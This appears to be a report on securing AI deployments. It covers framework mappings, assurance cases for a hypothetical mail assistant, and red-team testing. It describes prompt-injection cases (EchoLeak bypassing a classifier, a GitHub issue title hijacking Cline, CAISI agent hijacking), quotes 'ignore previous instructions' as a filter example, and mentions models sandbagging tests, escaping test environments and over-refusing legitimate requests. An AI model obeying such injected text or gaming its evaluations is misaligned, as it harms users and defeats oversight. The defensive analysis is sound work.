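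In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) drew up a list of ten causes of security failure in government bodies that use AI, based on the research literature. They then searched the text of five frameworks, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, for provisions on each cause. They rated a framework's coverage of a cause "full" if it had explicit controls or clear accountability, "partial" if it had general guidance that needs a lot of adaptation, and "none" if it had no relevant provision.

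They found that none of the five covers "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by employees without approval, in enough detail. This matters to the mail company, whose staff could paste a customer's email into a public chatbot even if the official assistant passes every test. The study has weaknesses. The researchers chose the ten causes themselves and had not yet tested the list with outside experts. They also give the AI RMF full marks on explainability for its "Explain function", but none of the framework's four functions has that name.

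OWASP's crosswalk of 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, published in September 2026, is the broadest of these projects. Its method is clearer from an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities, described in Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*. For each pairing of an OWASP list with a framework, contributors wrote a file listing which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. Users select the frameworks their company follows, and the software shows which vulnerabilities those frameworks don't cover. It can also produce a gap report for an auditor.

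The crosswalk saves a lot of reading, but the automatic check of its files covers only their sections, links and counts. It does not test whether a particular match makes sense. Users can score their coverage in 60 seconds, but a score produced that quickly is limited evidence of actual coverage. It depends on the user's own statement about which frameworks the company has implemented, although the user can also upload test results.

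Dhiman compares the texts of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act to test whether such matching is sound, and finds differences that no table of matching clauses can remove. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, whereas the Act concerns a particular system and its intended purpose. A credit-scoring system generally counts as high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, even if the company judges the risk to be small in its own assessment under the AI RMF.

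Dhiman therefore proposes that companies keep one set of controls and evidence but reach a separate verdict under each document. A single test report could then support both an ISO audit and a legal file, but the ISO certificate could not replace the legal assessment. Dhiman based the proposal on reading the documents and acknowledges that no one has yet tried it in a field study. The argument that a certificate cannot replace a legal assessment is convincing, however, because it does not depend on such a trial.

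### Why a mapping does not show that a control works

A mapping between frameworks shows that two passages cover the same subject. It doesn't show whether a company has implemented the control they describe, or whether that control would stop an attack.

Input validation, for example, appears in almost every framework. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires companies to validate text before passing it to a generative model, and to block or clean the text if they detect prompt injection. FINOS maps this control to input validation in SAIF and to "guardrails" in ATLAS. RAND maps a similar control to prompt injection in OWASP's list. A company with a filter that looks for "ignore previous instructions" could claim to have covered input validation under all of these documents.

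An attacker would only have to reword the email to get past the filter. The second part of FINOS's requirement applies only to injections that the filter detects, so a filter that missed every attack would not breach it. Microsoft had such a control, an injection classifier in front of Copilot, but the EchoLeak email got past it.

Errors also build up when people chain mappings. If a control in one framework partly matches a control in a second, which partly matches one in a third, the first and third controls may have almost nothing in common. Unusually, FINOS acknowledges that one of its own mappings is "one-way and lossy".

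When a language model draws up the mapping, it may invent categories that the framework does not contain. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends catching these with ordinary code and comparing the model's matches with a person's on a sample of, say, 20 to 30 controls. The measure it suggests is kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for luck:

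κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If the person and the model each mark 80% of pairs as a match and agree on 80% of the pairs, chance alone would produce 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only about 0.38. With a sample of 25 controls, the 95% confidence interval would run roughly from −0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be of much use. Even perfect agreement would show only that the person and the model read the documents the same way.

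A similar problem affects more rigorous methods. Huang and colleagues used fixed rules to rate attack techniques in five open-source projects, then raised the scores of selected controls to the maximum and recalculated the risk. The combined index fell from 198 to 184 in one project and from 324 to 266 in another. They had already proved that stronger controls can never raise a technique's feasibility under these rules, so the index could not have risen. Because the drop came from changing the scores, it does not show that any attacks failed.

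### One malicious email in five frameworks

The frameworks leave a lot of work to the engineer, as indirect prompt injection shows. For example, a stranger could send the mail assistant an email with hidden instructions to look up another customer and send that customer's record to an outside address.

In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, through the title of a GitHub issue, a public report about a piece of software. According to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), the title led an AI model to install a malicious package, which made it possible to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline.

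The table shows what an engineer would learn about the email from each of five frameworks. The ATLAS entry comes from PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue.

| Framework | What the engineer should do | What the engineer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Build the system to withstand attacks, and give it only the access it needs | Nearly everything about the method |
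| MITRE ATLAS | Validate what goes into and comes out of the agent's tools and data sources, using software outside the agent | What to check for and what to block |
| SAIF | Filter inputs and outputs, and test with hostile prompts; under other risks, limit permissions and have the user approve actions | Which permissions to remove, and who can approve 200,000 messages a day |
| FINOS | Validate text before the model reads it, and block or clean any injection detected | How good the detection must be |
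| AISVS | Validate untrusted text, including what MCP tools return, before the model reads it; check authorisation for each tool; and have a person approve high-impact actions | Which actions are high-impact, and how many attacks the screening may miss |

AISVS helps the engineer most, but its screening requirement covers only text that arrives through MCP. If the assistant receives email by another route, the engineer has to extend the requirement to that route.

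The best defence against this email is still the two rules in ordinary code that limit searches to the customer's own record and replies to the address on file. None of the five frameworks contains these rules, because they depend on what this assistant is for. SC Media reports that OWASP's general advice is to limit what a model can reach and to check its output with deterministic code. That advice is helpful, but the company needs its threat model and security policy to turn it into specific rules.

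### Choosing frameworks for the mail assistant

It makes sense for a company to start with its legal duties, because they are mandatory, and then choose a threat catalogue, a control set and a verification standard. If it tried to follow every framework, it would spend most of its time on paperwork.

The mail assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, but that would change if the company also used it to screen job applicants. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for listed uses, such as screening applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Act's transparency rules may also apply, since the assistant writes to members of the public. The company's main legal duty on security comes from data protection law, and some customers may add requirements by contract.

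The company checks its threat model for gaps against the two OWASP Top 10 lists, which are short and written for developers. "Improper output handling", for instance, matches none of the six threats the team ranked. The team should find out whether a draft reply can load images when an employee opens it, since that was how the data got out in EchoLeak. ATLAS will be more useful later, when testers plan a multi-step attack. Cisco's catalogue would add little for this system.

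SAIF's 24 controls might be enough for a small company with a simple chatbot. The mail company chooses CSA's matrix because it needs to divide responsibilities with a supplier and ask it detailed questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) defines an AI customer as an organisation that "consumes AI services, platforms, or applications". The company fits this role, but it also built the assistant, so it should take on the controls for application providers as well. It asks the supplier to complete CSA's questionnaire and treats the answers as unverified until it sees evidence for them.

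OWASP's descriptions suggest verifying the assistant at AISVS Level 2, since it deals with customers and handles personal data. But the company's threat model assumes attacks by criminal groups that can spend up to $1 million on an operation. Level 2 may be too low for the parts such a group would attack first, so the company applies Level 3 to the chapters on access control and agents. It leaves out the chapter on training data because it does not train a model, and the chapter on MCP unless it uses that protocol. It also records the version number with each requirement, as OWASP recommends, because the numbering may change.

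AISVS sets no limit on successful attacks, so the company has to set its own before testing begins, when nobody knows which limit the assistant would pass. The company starts from the rule in its security policy that no email may cause the assistant to send a customer's record to anyone outside the company except that customer.

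## Building the assurance case

An assurance case gives people a reason, in a form they can check, to believe that the mail company's assistant will obey the policy against leaking customer records. The policy alone doesn't give them that reason. An assurance case contains a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. A folder of test reports lacks the argument, so readers have to work out for themselves why the results should reassure them.

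### Where assurance cases come from

Assurance cases come from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted safety cases in 1965. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), safety cases began to include an explicit argument for how the design, checks and tests together made a system safe in the 1970s, and engineers began to organise that argument around claims in the 1990s. An assurance case applies the same method to any property of a system, including its security.

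The structure draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which describes how people argue in practice. Someone makes a claim and offers data for it. A warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, and backing is the support for the warrant. A qualifier indicates how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which it would fail. Suppose a tester reports that a month of attacks on an assistant all failed, and the owner concludes that the assistant resists attack. The warrant is that a month of work by these testers would have exposed any serious vulnerability, which is the shakiest part of the argument and is usually missing from test reports.

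ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is the international standard on systems and software assurance. NIST's glossary takes the phrase "grounds for justified confidence" from Part 1. Part 2 requires an assurance case to have a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality, so a bad case can conform.

### The parts and the two notations

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree with the main claim at the top. The two common notations are Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which mostly use different names for the same parts.

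| Part | What it is | Name in CAE | Name in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that is either true or false | Claim | Goal |
| Strategy | The reasoning that divides a claim into smaller ones | Argument | Strategy |
| Evidence | A record of something observed, such as a test result or a configuration file | Evidence | Solution |
| Context | Information that fixes what a claim means, such as a definition of "record" | Usually a note | Context |
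| Assumption | Something the case relies on without proving it | Side claim without evidence | Assumption |
| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence | Counterclaim, in extended versions | Counterclaim, in extended versions |

The choice between GSN and CAE matters much less than the content of the safety case. GSN is well established in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite 2014 figures showing that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) preferred CAE in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because newcomers find its diagrams easier to read.

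A side claim is a condition that a step in the argument needs. If an engineer argues that a system is secure because four routes into it are closed, the step needs the side claim that there are no other routes. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive where possible, meaning the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Trying to make a step deductive exposes gaps in the argument as missing side claims.

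They also distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim, for example when testers attacked an older version of the product. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, for example when a tester extracts a customer's record.

### A claim that can fail

"The assistant is secure" is a poor top claim because nothing could refute it. After a leak, the owner could reply that the attacker was unusually skilled, that the data was not sensitive, or that the supplier had changed the model since the tests. A useful claim removes these excuses in advance by naming the system version, the attacker, the asset, a limit and a period. The mail company writes:

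> Attackers up to OC3 who can send the assistant email or write in customer records will succeed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to make it disclose a customer's record to anyone outside the company except that customer. This claim covers the 90 days after release, while version 1.0 of the assistant runs on the model version we tested.

OC3 is the tier of criminal groups and insiders. If the assistant faces 20 attacks a day, which is the guess in the threat model, it will face 1,800 in 90 days, and a second leak would refute the claim.

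The company's policy still forbids every leak. The limit is what the company thinks it can demonstrate, and a director has to accept the remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer's choice between making a very strong claim with less confidence and making a weaker claim with more.

The case also needs to state its context and assumptions. An "attempt" is one email, or one edit to a record, intended to cause a disclosure. A "record" includes any part of a record, even paraphrased. The company assumes that whoever reads the mailbox on file is the customer, and that nobody has broken into the supplier's servers. The claim does not cover the second threat on the company's list, false bank details, which needs a separate case.

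### What an adversary changes

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method from the nuclear industry in which engineers test a system on random inputs that follow its expected pattern of use. If the system runs for a long time without failing, the engineers infer how rarely it will fail in service. This inference works for accidental failures because the inputs in service will resemble the test inputs, but it fails against an attacker who looks for inputs that don't.

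In a security case, every branch has to meet the limit by itself, because an attacker can keep to the weakest one. A case against accidents might tolerate one weak branch that few messages reach, since accidents are spread across a system roughly in proportion to use.

Under the threat model, an attacker can resend an email that works, which would make the limit of 1 in 1,000 meaningless within the hour. The company therefore adds a control that cuts off the assistant's access to customer records after the first confirmed disclosure, until engineers have fixed the cause.

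Such differences help explain why safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A security case also needs to be kept from potential attackers because it lists the system's weak points, so customers may receive only a summary.

### The mail assistant's case

The company has now written its two rules in ordinary code. They limit each search to the customer's own record and each reply to the address on file. A server also strips links and images from drafts before an employee opens them.

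The strategy is to split the top claim by attack route. Each of the first four subclaims is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by a given route succeed, and the fifth is the side claim that there are no other routes.

| Route | Why the subclaim should hold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An email leads the assistant to send out another customer's record | The two rules run outside the model, so hostile text cannot change them | Code review; tests of both rules; attack tests on the whole assistant |
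| 2. Text planted in a customer record does the same | The rules apply whoever wrote the text | Attack tests with planted text; a list of who can edit the fields; the log of edits |
| 3. An impostor obtains a customer's record | Replies go to the address on file, which the assistant cannot change | Permission settings; testers' attempts to talk staff into changing an address |
| 4. A draft leaks a record when an employee opens it | The server has already removed links and images | Tests in every mail program the staff use; network logs from those tests |
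| 5. None: no other route exists | The data-flow diagram matches the traffic that engineers observe | The diagram; server traffic logs; a review by an engineer from outside the team |

The step from these subclaims to the top claim is deductive. If attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts on every route, they do so overall, whatever mix of routes the attackers choose. If the fifth subclaim is false, the assistant could leak records every day even if the other four are true.

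Because of the two rules, the first two branches do not depend on the model resisting prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies similar restrictions to ten kinds of agent, so the company can cite it for the reasoning but still has to show that its own code works.

Nobody has run the attack tests yet, so the last column is the company's test plan. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking such gaps with a side claim that is explicitly unsupported by evidence, so that readers don't mistake a plan for a finished case.

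### Three defeaters and the answers

If a claim has an unresolved defeater, Barrett and colleagues treat that claim and every claim above it as unsupported. The mail company's reviewers raise three defeaters.

The first concerns approvals. Customers sometimes write from a new address and ask for their record there, and an employee can then approve one use of the sending tool that is exempt from the address rule. Hostile text in the same conversation might make the assistant use that approval to message a stranger before it replies to the customer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this weakness in formal models of agents. Approving a tool gives the agent a "budget of one" that the injection can use first, whereas approving the exact call is secure in the paper's model, provided the language model eventually stops following the injection. The company's reviewers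 confirm that its design has this flaw, so the company changes it to have the employee approve one particular message, including its recipient and contents, and the code sends only that message. An employee could still approve a message to an impostor, which testers will try under the third branch.

The supplier might also change the model after the tests. The company addresses this partly by wording its claim to lapse when the model changes. Its contract lets it stay on the old version for a while, and its software checks daily which version the supplier reports. That report could be wrong, but the two rules would still work.

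The third defeater is that a criminal group would try harder than the testers. The company can't afford ten professionals for several months, so it adds a test that depends less on the testers' skill. Engineers replace the model with a program that requests the most damaging searches and messages they can think of, as if an attacker already controlled the model. If the code blocks all of these requests, an attacker will gain little from better-worded emails on the first two routes. The test does not help with the third route, where the target is an employee on the telephone. Some doubt remains there, and the director who signs the case has to accept it by name.

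### Published patterns for AI

Goemans and colleagues list three ways to argue that an AI system won't do something harmful: the system can't do it (inability), safeguards would stop it (control), or the system could do it but reliably won't (trustworthiness). The mail assistant can send a record to a stranger, so its case relies on control.

The template by Goemans and colleagues argues from inability that releasing a model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It proceeds by replacing a vague claim with ones that evaluators can test:

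1. Split the risk into conventional attacks and new kinds that nobody has seen yet.
2. For conventional attacks, choose risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. An example is a non-expert who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. Replace each risk model with proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string.
4. Measure the model's performance, alone or with human help, and compare it with what attackers of different skill could do unaided.

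Each replacement needs a side claim, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks or that the evaluators elicited the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues identify troublesome defeaters, including that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues object that this branch has no argument connecting the claim to the evidence.

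The larger problem is that inability arguments stop holding as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, allows them only until a model has dangerous capabilities. After that, the case has to rest on mitigations. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deliberately underperform in tests. A developer using their template now would have to test whether its model can.

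*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with a dangerous model. Because the developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of harm, it argues that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain against the hours they spend. Testers who would have lost their accounts continue, but the developer adds time to their recorded hours, based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. An "uplift model" combines these results with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, and calculates the difference between the risk with the assistant and the risk without it.

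The developer also forecasts risk a month ahead and claims that it can correct any rise within that one-month deadline. Measuring effort suits security better than counting successes in a fixed set of prompts, because it shows how much harder a safeguard makes an attack. But the final figure depends heavily on surveys of experts, and the case covers only novices with less than $30,000. The mail company could use the effort curve and the deadline without the uplift model.

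*Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) presents a pattern for keeping track of attacks. It uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of things and the relations between them, to record, for instance, that a certain attack with mixed Chinese and English characters succeeds half the time against a certain model. The pattern links these entries to a GSN case in which attacks appear as counterclaims, so software can look up the attack success rates behind a claim. This would help a team that has to add new attacks every week. However, the paper shows the pattern only on toy examples, and people have to enter the knowledge by hand.

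*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts claims, arguments and evidence into categories. A claim can be that a system is safe outright, safe by comparison, safe under stated conditions, or safe because of something it cannot do. Arguments can be based on layers of controls, comparison with another system, estimates of risk, causes, limits on capability, or conformity with a standard. Evidence falls into seven families, from tests to formal proofs. The categories overlap, and the mail company's claim fits at least two of them.

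The gaps Lee and colleagues found are more useful than the categories. Many claims that a system is "no worse" than another don't establish whether the other system was any good. Many cases omit how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence is. At most about a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release. Some of the taxonomy's example arguments are also weak for security. In one, a new model is judged safe because it matches its predecessors on safety benchmarks and they ran for a year without trouble, but an attacker may find a way into the new model that didn't exist in the old ones.

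### How confident can anyone be?

A subclaim may be well supported and still be wrong. Suppose the mail company is 95% confident in each of its five subclaims, all of which the top claim needs. If they are independent, confidence in all five together is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If they are not independent, the company can add up the doubts. Each subclaim carries a doubt of 5%, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum, so joint confidence is at least

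1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

The bound holds however the subclaims depend on one another, and it is exact if no two of them can be false together. These figures measure confidence in the claim and are separate from the attack rate of 1 in 1,000 that the claim states. If the parts are independent, the company would need about 99% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole case.

Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a fragment of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The fragment has seven parts, so a joint confidence of 95% requires about 99.3% in each, which they doubt anyone could reach for claims about future events. With more modest illustrative figures, multiplying the confidences gave 0.2, and the doubts summed to more than one, which left a lower bound of zero.

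One objection is that people invent the numbers, since nobody has observed enough similar companies to know how often such subclaims turn out true. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by slightly changing the proposers' own examples. The product rule also penalises careful teams, because spelling out an extra condition lowers the score.

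Barrett and colleagues try to make the estimates less arbitrary by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their judgements over several rounds. Other people can repeat the procedure, but the panel can give the same wrong answer every time. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that instead counts how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, have been resolved out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. This avoids invented probabilities, but the one unresolved defeater may be enough to invalidate the case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's later view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

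Numbers are more useful for judging one piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(e|c), and if it were false, P(e|¬c). One measure of its weight is

[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)]

A week of ordinary mail without a leak is perhaps 99% likely if the assistant resists attack and 95% likely if it doesn't, so the weight of this evidence is about 0.02. A month in which skilled attackers fail might be 95% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, for a weight of about 0.65. These inputs are guesses too, but the ranking would stay the same even if they changed a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly use "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers.

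The mail company does the same and puts no overall percentage in its case. It tells the director that the third branch is the weakest and explains why.

### The case against assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the Nimrod crash as an example of the resulting confirmation bias. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because of its long record.

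The usual remedy is to have someone argue against the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first within the team, then from colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally from outsiders. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest a "countercase", in which a second team argues that the top claim is false. This is sound advice for security, where one good defeater is enough to undermine the claim, but it works only if the critics can delay the release.

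A second criticism is that cases turn into paperwork. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a document is written only to approve what a company has already decided. Feakins and colleagues see this danger in much of the AI work, because developers write the case just before release and argue mainly that their tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the argument for its safety. They want cases to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. The mail company has already changed the approval process because of its case, before running any attack tests. A case written the week before release would probably have come too late to prompt that change.

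The hardest criticism to answer is that there is little evidence that assurance cases improve outcomes. Industries that adopted them often changed their rules, inspections and equipment in the same years, so a fall in accidents is weak evidence that the cases worked. According to Feakins and colleagues, two influential papers on AI safety cases justify the method by its use in other industries. That use shows only that regulators and engineers there have found the method worth keeping. There is even less evidence in security, and Bloomfield and Rushby, who advocate assurance cases, wrote in 2020 that they had seen cases "floundering" in security-focused applications.

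The assurance case can still be defended on modest grounds, because it lets a reader see which conclusion depends on which result. The company needs the tests, code reviews and logs anyway, and the case adds some weeks of work to connect them. That work seems worthwhile for a system that can send customers' records, but probably not for a chatbot that gives out opening hours.

### Using language models to find defeaters and draft cases

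Finding defeaters is slow work, and language models are fairly good at it. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams and one for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had already written for these claims, and partly matched more than a third. It tended to miss doubts about unstated assumptions, such as whether the collider's software was monitoring the right signal. It also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked, including bird attacks.

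GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so a current model would probably match more. Deciding which suggestions deserve attention is harder, because the model also produced repetitive and far-fetched ones. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two safety experts had rated 171 machine-written defeaters. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, never rose above 0.44. They agreed on whether the defeaters for a car's cruise control gave a good reason in only 42 of 75 cases, about what chance would produce. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the ratings the experts agreed on, and it gave more consistent results, but it cannot show which expert was right where they disagreed.

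Drafting whole cases is riskier. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searched a small company's documents and wrote 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitor. The cases addressed seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital parts. They contained 356 pieces of evidence, of which 307 (86%) referred to a source in the company's files. The other 49 may point to gaps in the documentation, which would be useful to know before an audit.

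Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this figure measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. A second model, which checked whether each statement supported the next, was right 88% of the time, but was tested on only 24 pairs of statements. Only one expert judged the model's explanations. That expert was the product's owner and a co-author of the paper, and agreed with the model's verdicts at most half the time.

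A useless defeater from a model wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but a false, fluent statement in a finished case may mislead everyone who relies on it. The mail company therefore asks a model to suggest defeaters for each of its five subclaims and has an engineer sort through them. It requires anyone who enters a piece of evidence to open the file first.

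## Testing a system by attacking it

The mail company has only planned the attack tests in its assurance case. Before anyone runs them, it has to decide what counts as a successful attack, what to tell the testers and how long to let them try. These choices can affect the result more than the system does. In one US government experiment, a new attack hijacked an AI agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack on the same agent.

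### Setting up the test

A test starts from the claim it checks. The mail company has claimed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts will make version 1.0 of the assistant disclose a customer's record to an outsider. The testers therefore need version 1.0 with the same tools, permissions and filters as the released product. Attacking only the model would leave out the two rules in ordinary code on which most of the case depends. A separate run with those rules switched off is also useful, because it shows how often attacks succeed against the model and so how much the company relies on the code. The company keeps those results separate from the main ones.

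A successful attack needs a definition that any two people would apply the same way. The company fills a copy of its database with invented customers and puts a unique string in each record, such as a made-up account number. A program then searches everything the assistant sends for strings that belong to someone other than the recipient. This check is quick and leaves little room for dispute, but it misses paraphrased records, which the claim also counts as disclosures, so somebody has to read the messages to find them.

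Language models can do some of that reading. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of three Anthropic models in which an apparent jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's random errors, but it can't correct an error that all five share. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can fool judge models. Because a program that searches for high-scoring attacks may find text that misleads the judge without affecting the system, the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

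The company must also decide what the testers may know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible output, and attackers who see only the output itself. A stranger who emails the assistant is in the last group at best. But security engineers traditionally assume that an attacker knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. The mail company gives its testers the design, the system prompt and the code of both rules, because a dishonest employee could sell the same material to a gang and because testers who had to work it out themselves would have less time to attack.

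The plan should also state how many testers will take part, what skills they have, how many hours they will work and how much computing power they can use. A success rate of 0% is weak evidence of security after an afternoon of attacks but fairly good evidence after a month. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all. A company usually wants to know how hard its system is to break, so it should record how many hours went into each successful attack.

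For every attempt, the log records the attack text, the versions of the model and software, the settings, each search and message the assistant requested, the final output and the verdict. It includes failed attempts because they are needed to calculate a success rate. The company also marks near misses, such as when the model requests another customer's record and the code blocks the request. Even though no record has leaked, the engineers will want to know how the attacker got that far.

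After each fix, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and then look for a way around the fix. Repeating the attacks proves little by itself, because the engineers may have blocked only the wordings they saw. The company therefore withholds some of the successful attacks from the engineers until the retest.

### Benchmarks, automated attackers and people

Testers can use a stored set of attacks, a program that invents attacks, or people. Each method misses things that another would catch.

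| Method | What it can find | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Known weaknesses, including old ones that return after an update | New attacks, and anything peculiar to this system | On every new version |
| Automated attacker | Wordings that people would not think of, over thousands of attempts | Routes its designers did not give it, such as telephoning an employee | Before release and after any change to a defence |
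| Human red team | Unexpected routes, and combinations of small flaws | Whatever the testers have no time for | Before release and after major changes |

A benchmark costs little to run and is repeatable, so it works well for comparing two versions of the same product. Its scores become less informative over time because developers may train their models on the published attacks and attackers invent new ones. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) adds that an agent under test can manipulate or escape a badly built test environment, so a good score may reflect a flaw in the benchmark.

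An automated attacker works in a loop. It proposes a batch of attacks, tries them, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. How well this works depends on how the results are scored. If the score shows only whether an attack succeeded, and none has, the program has no way to rank the failed attacks. Designers therefore tend to give partial credit, for example when the assistant attempts a forbidden search.

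*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) presents a benchmark in which automated attackers can adjust their approach over up to ten rounds. Its designers ran a competition in March and April 2026 with 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all built on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Competitors could practise on 10 scenarios, but the scoring used 21 others, so a program tuned to the practice set gained little. In a baseline run with 50 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three, so an average over all 21 would be a poor guide to individual scenarios.

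Human testers are better at noticing when the easiest way in is missing from the test plan. They are also expensive and vary a lot in skill, and their tests can't be repeated exactly because they learn from the first attempt. The mail company uses all three methods on the first two routes in its case, hostile emails and text planted in records. For the third, where an impostor persuades an employee to change an address, it has to rely on human testers.

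### What a defence costs honest users

An assistant that refused every message would pass every attack test. The company therefore also tests the assistant on ordinary emails and measures how often it handles them correctly and how often it refuses or holds back a harmless one (a false refusal).

Small error rates matter at this scale. If a filter wrongly held 1% of the 200,000 daily messages, staff would review 2,000 legitimate emails a day to catch at most 20 attacks. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real attack will probably stop reading carefully.

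Systems that resist attacks better often refuse more legitimate requests too. Nasr and colleagues found that many attacks that got past filters looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block much more legitimate text. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in tests of cybersecurity requests to a coding agent, its model Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

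All these measurements have to come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a seller could quote an attack success rate measured with a strict filter and task performance measured with a lenient one.

### How new attacks change old scores

The 11% and 81% figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

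CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the chat program Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo.

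Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote new attacks against this model using a random selection of the workspace tasks, then tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so the attackers hadn't needed to know the details of the system.

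Setting tasks aside was good practice because it ruled out the possibility that the attacks worked only on the tasks the team had practised on. But the experiment covers only one model, which is now two years old, so the 81% figure can't be used to estimate the security of current models. The gap between the two figures is more useful, because the October version resisted the known attacks much better than the version before it, and a buyer who looked only at that improvement would have badly overestimated its security.

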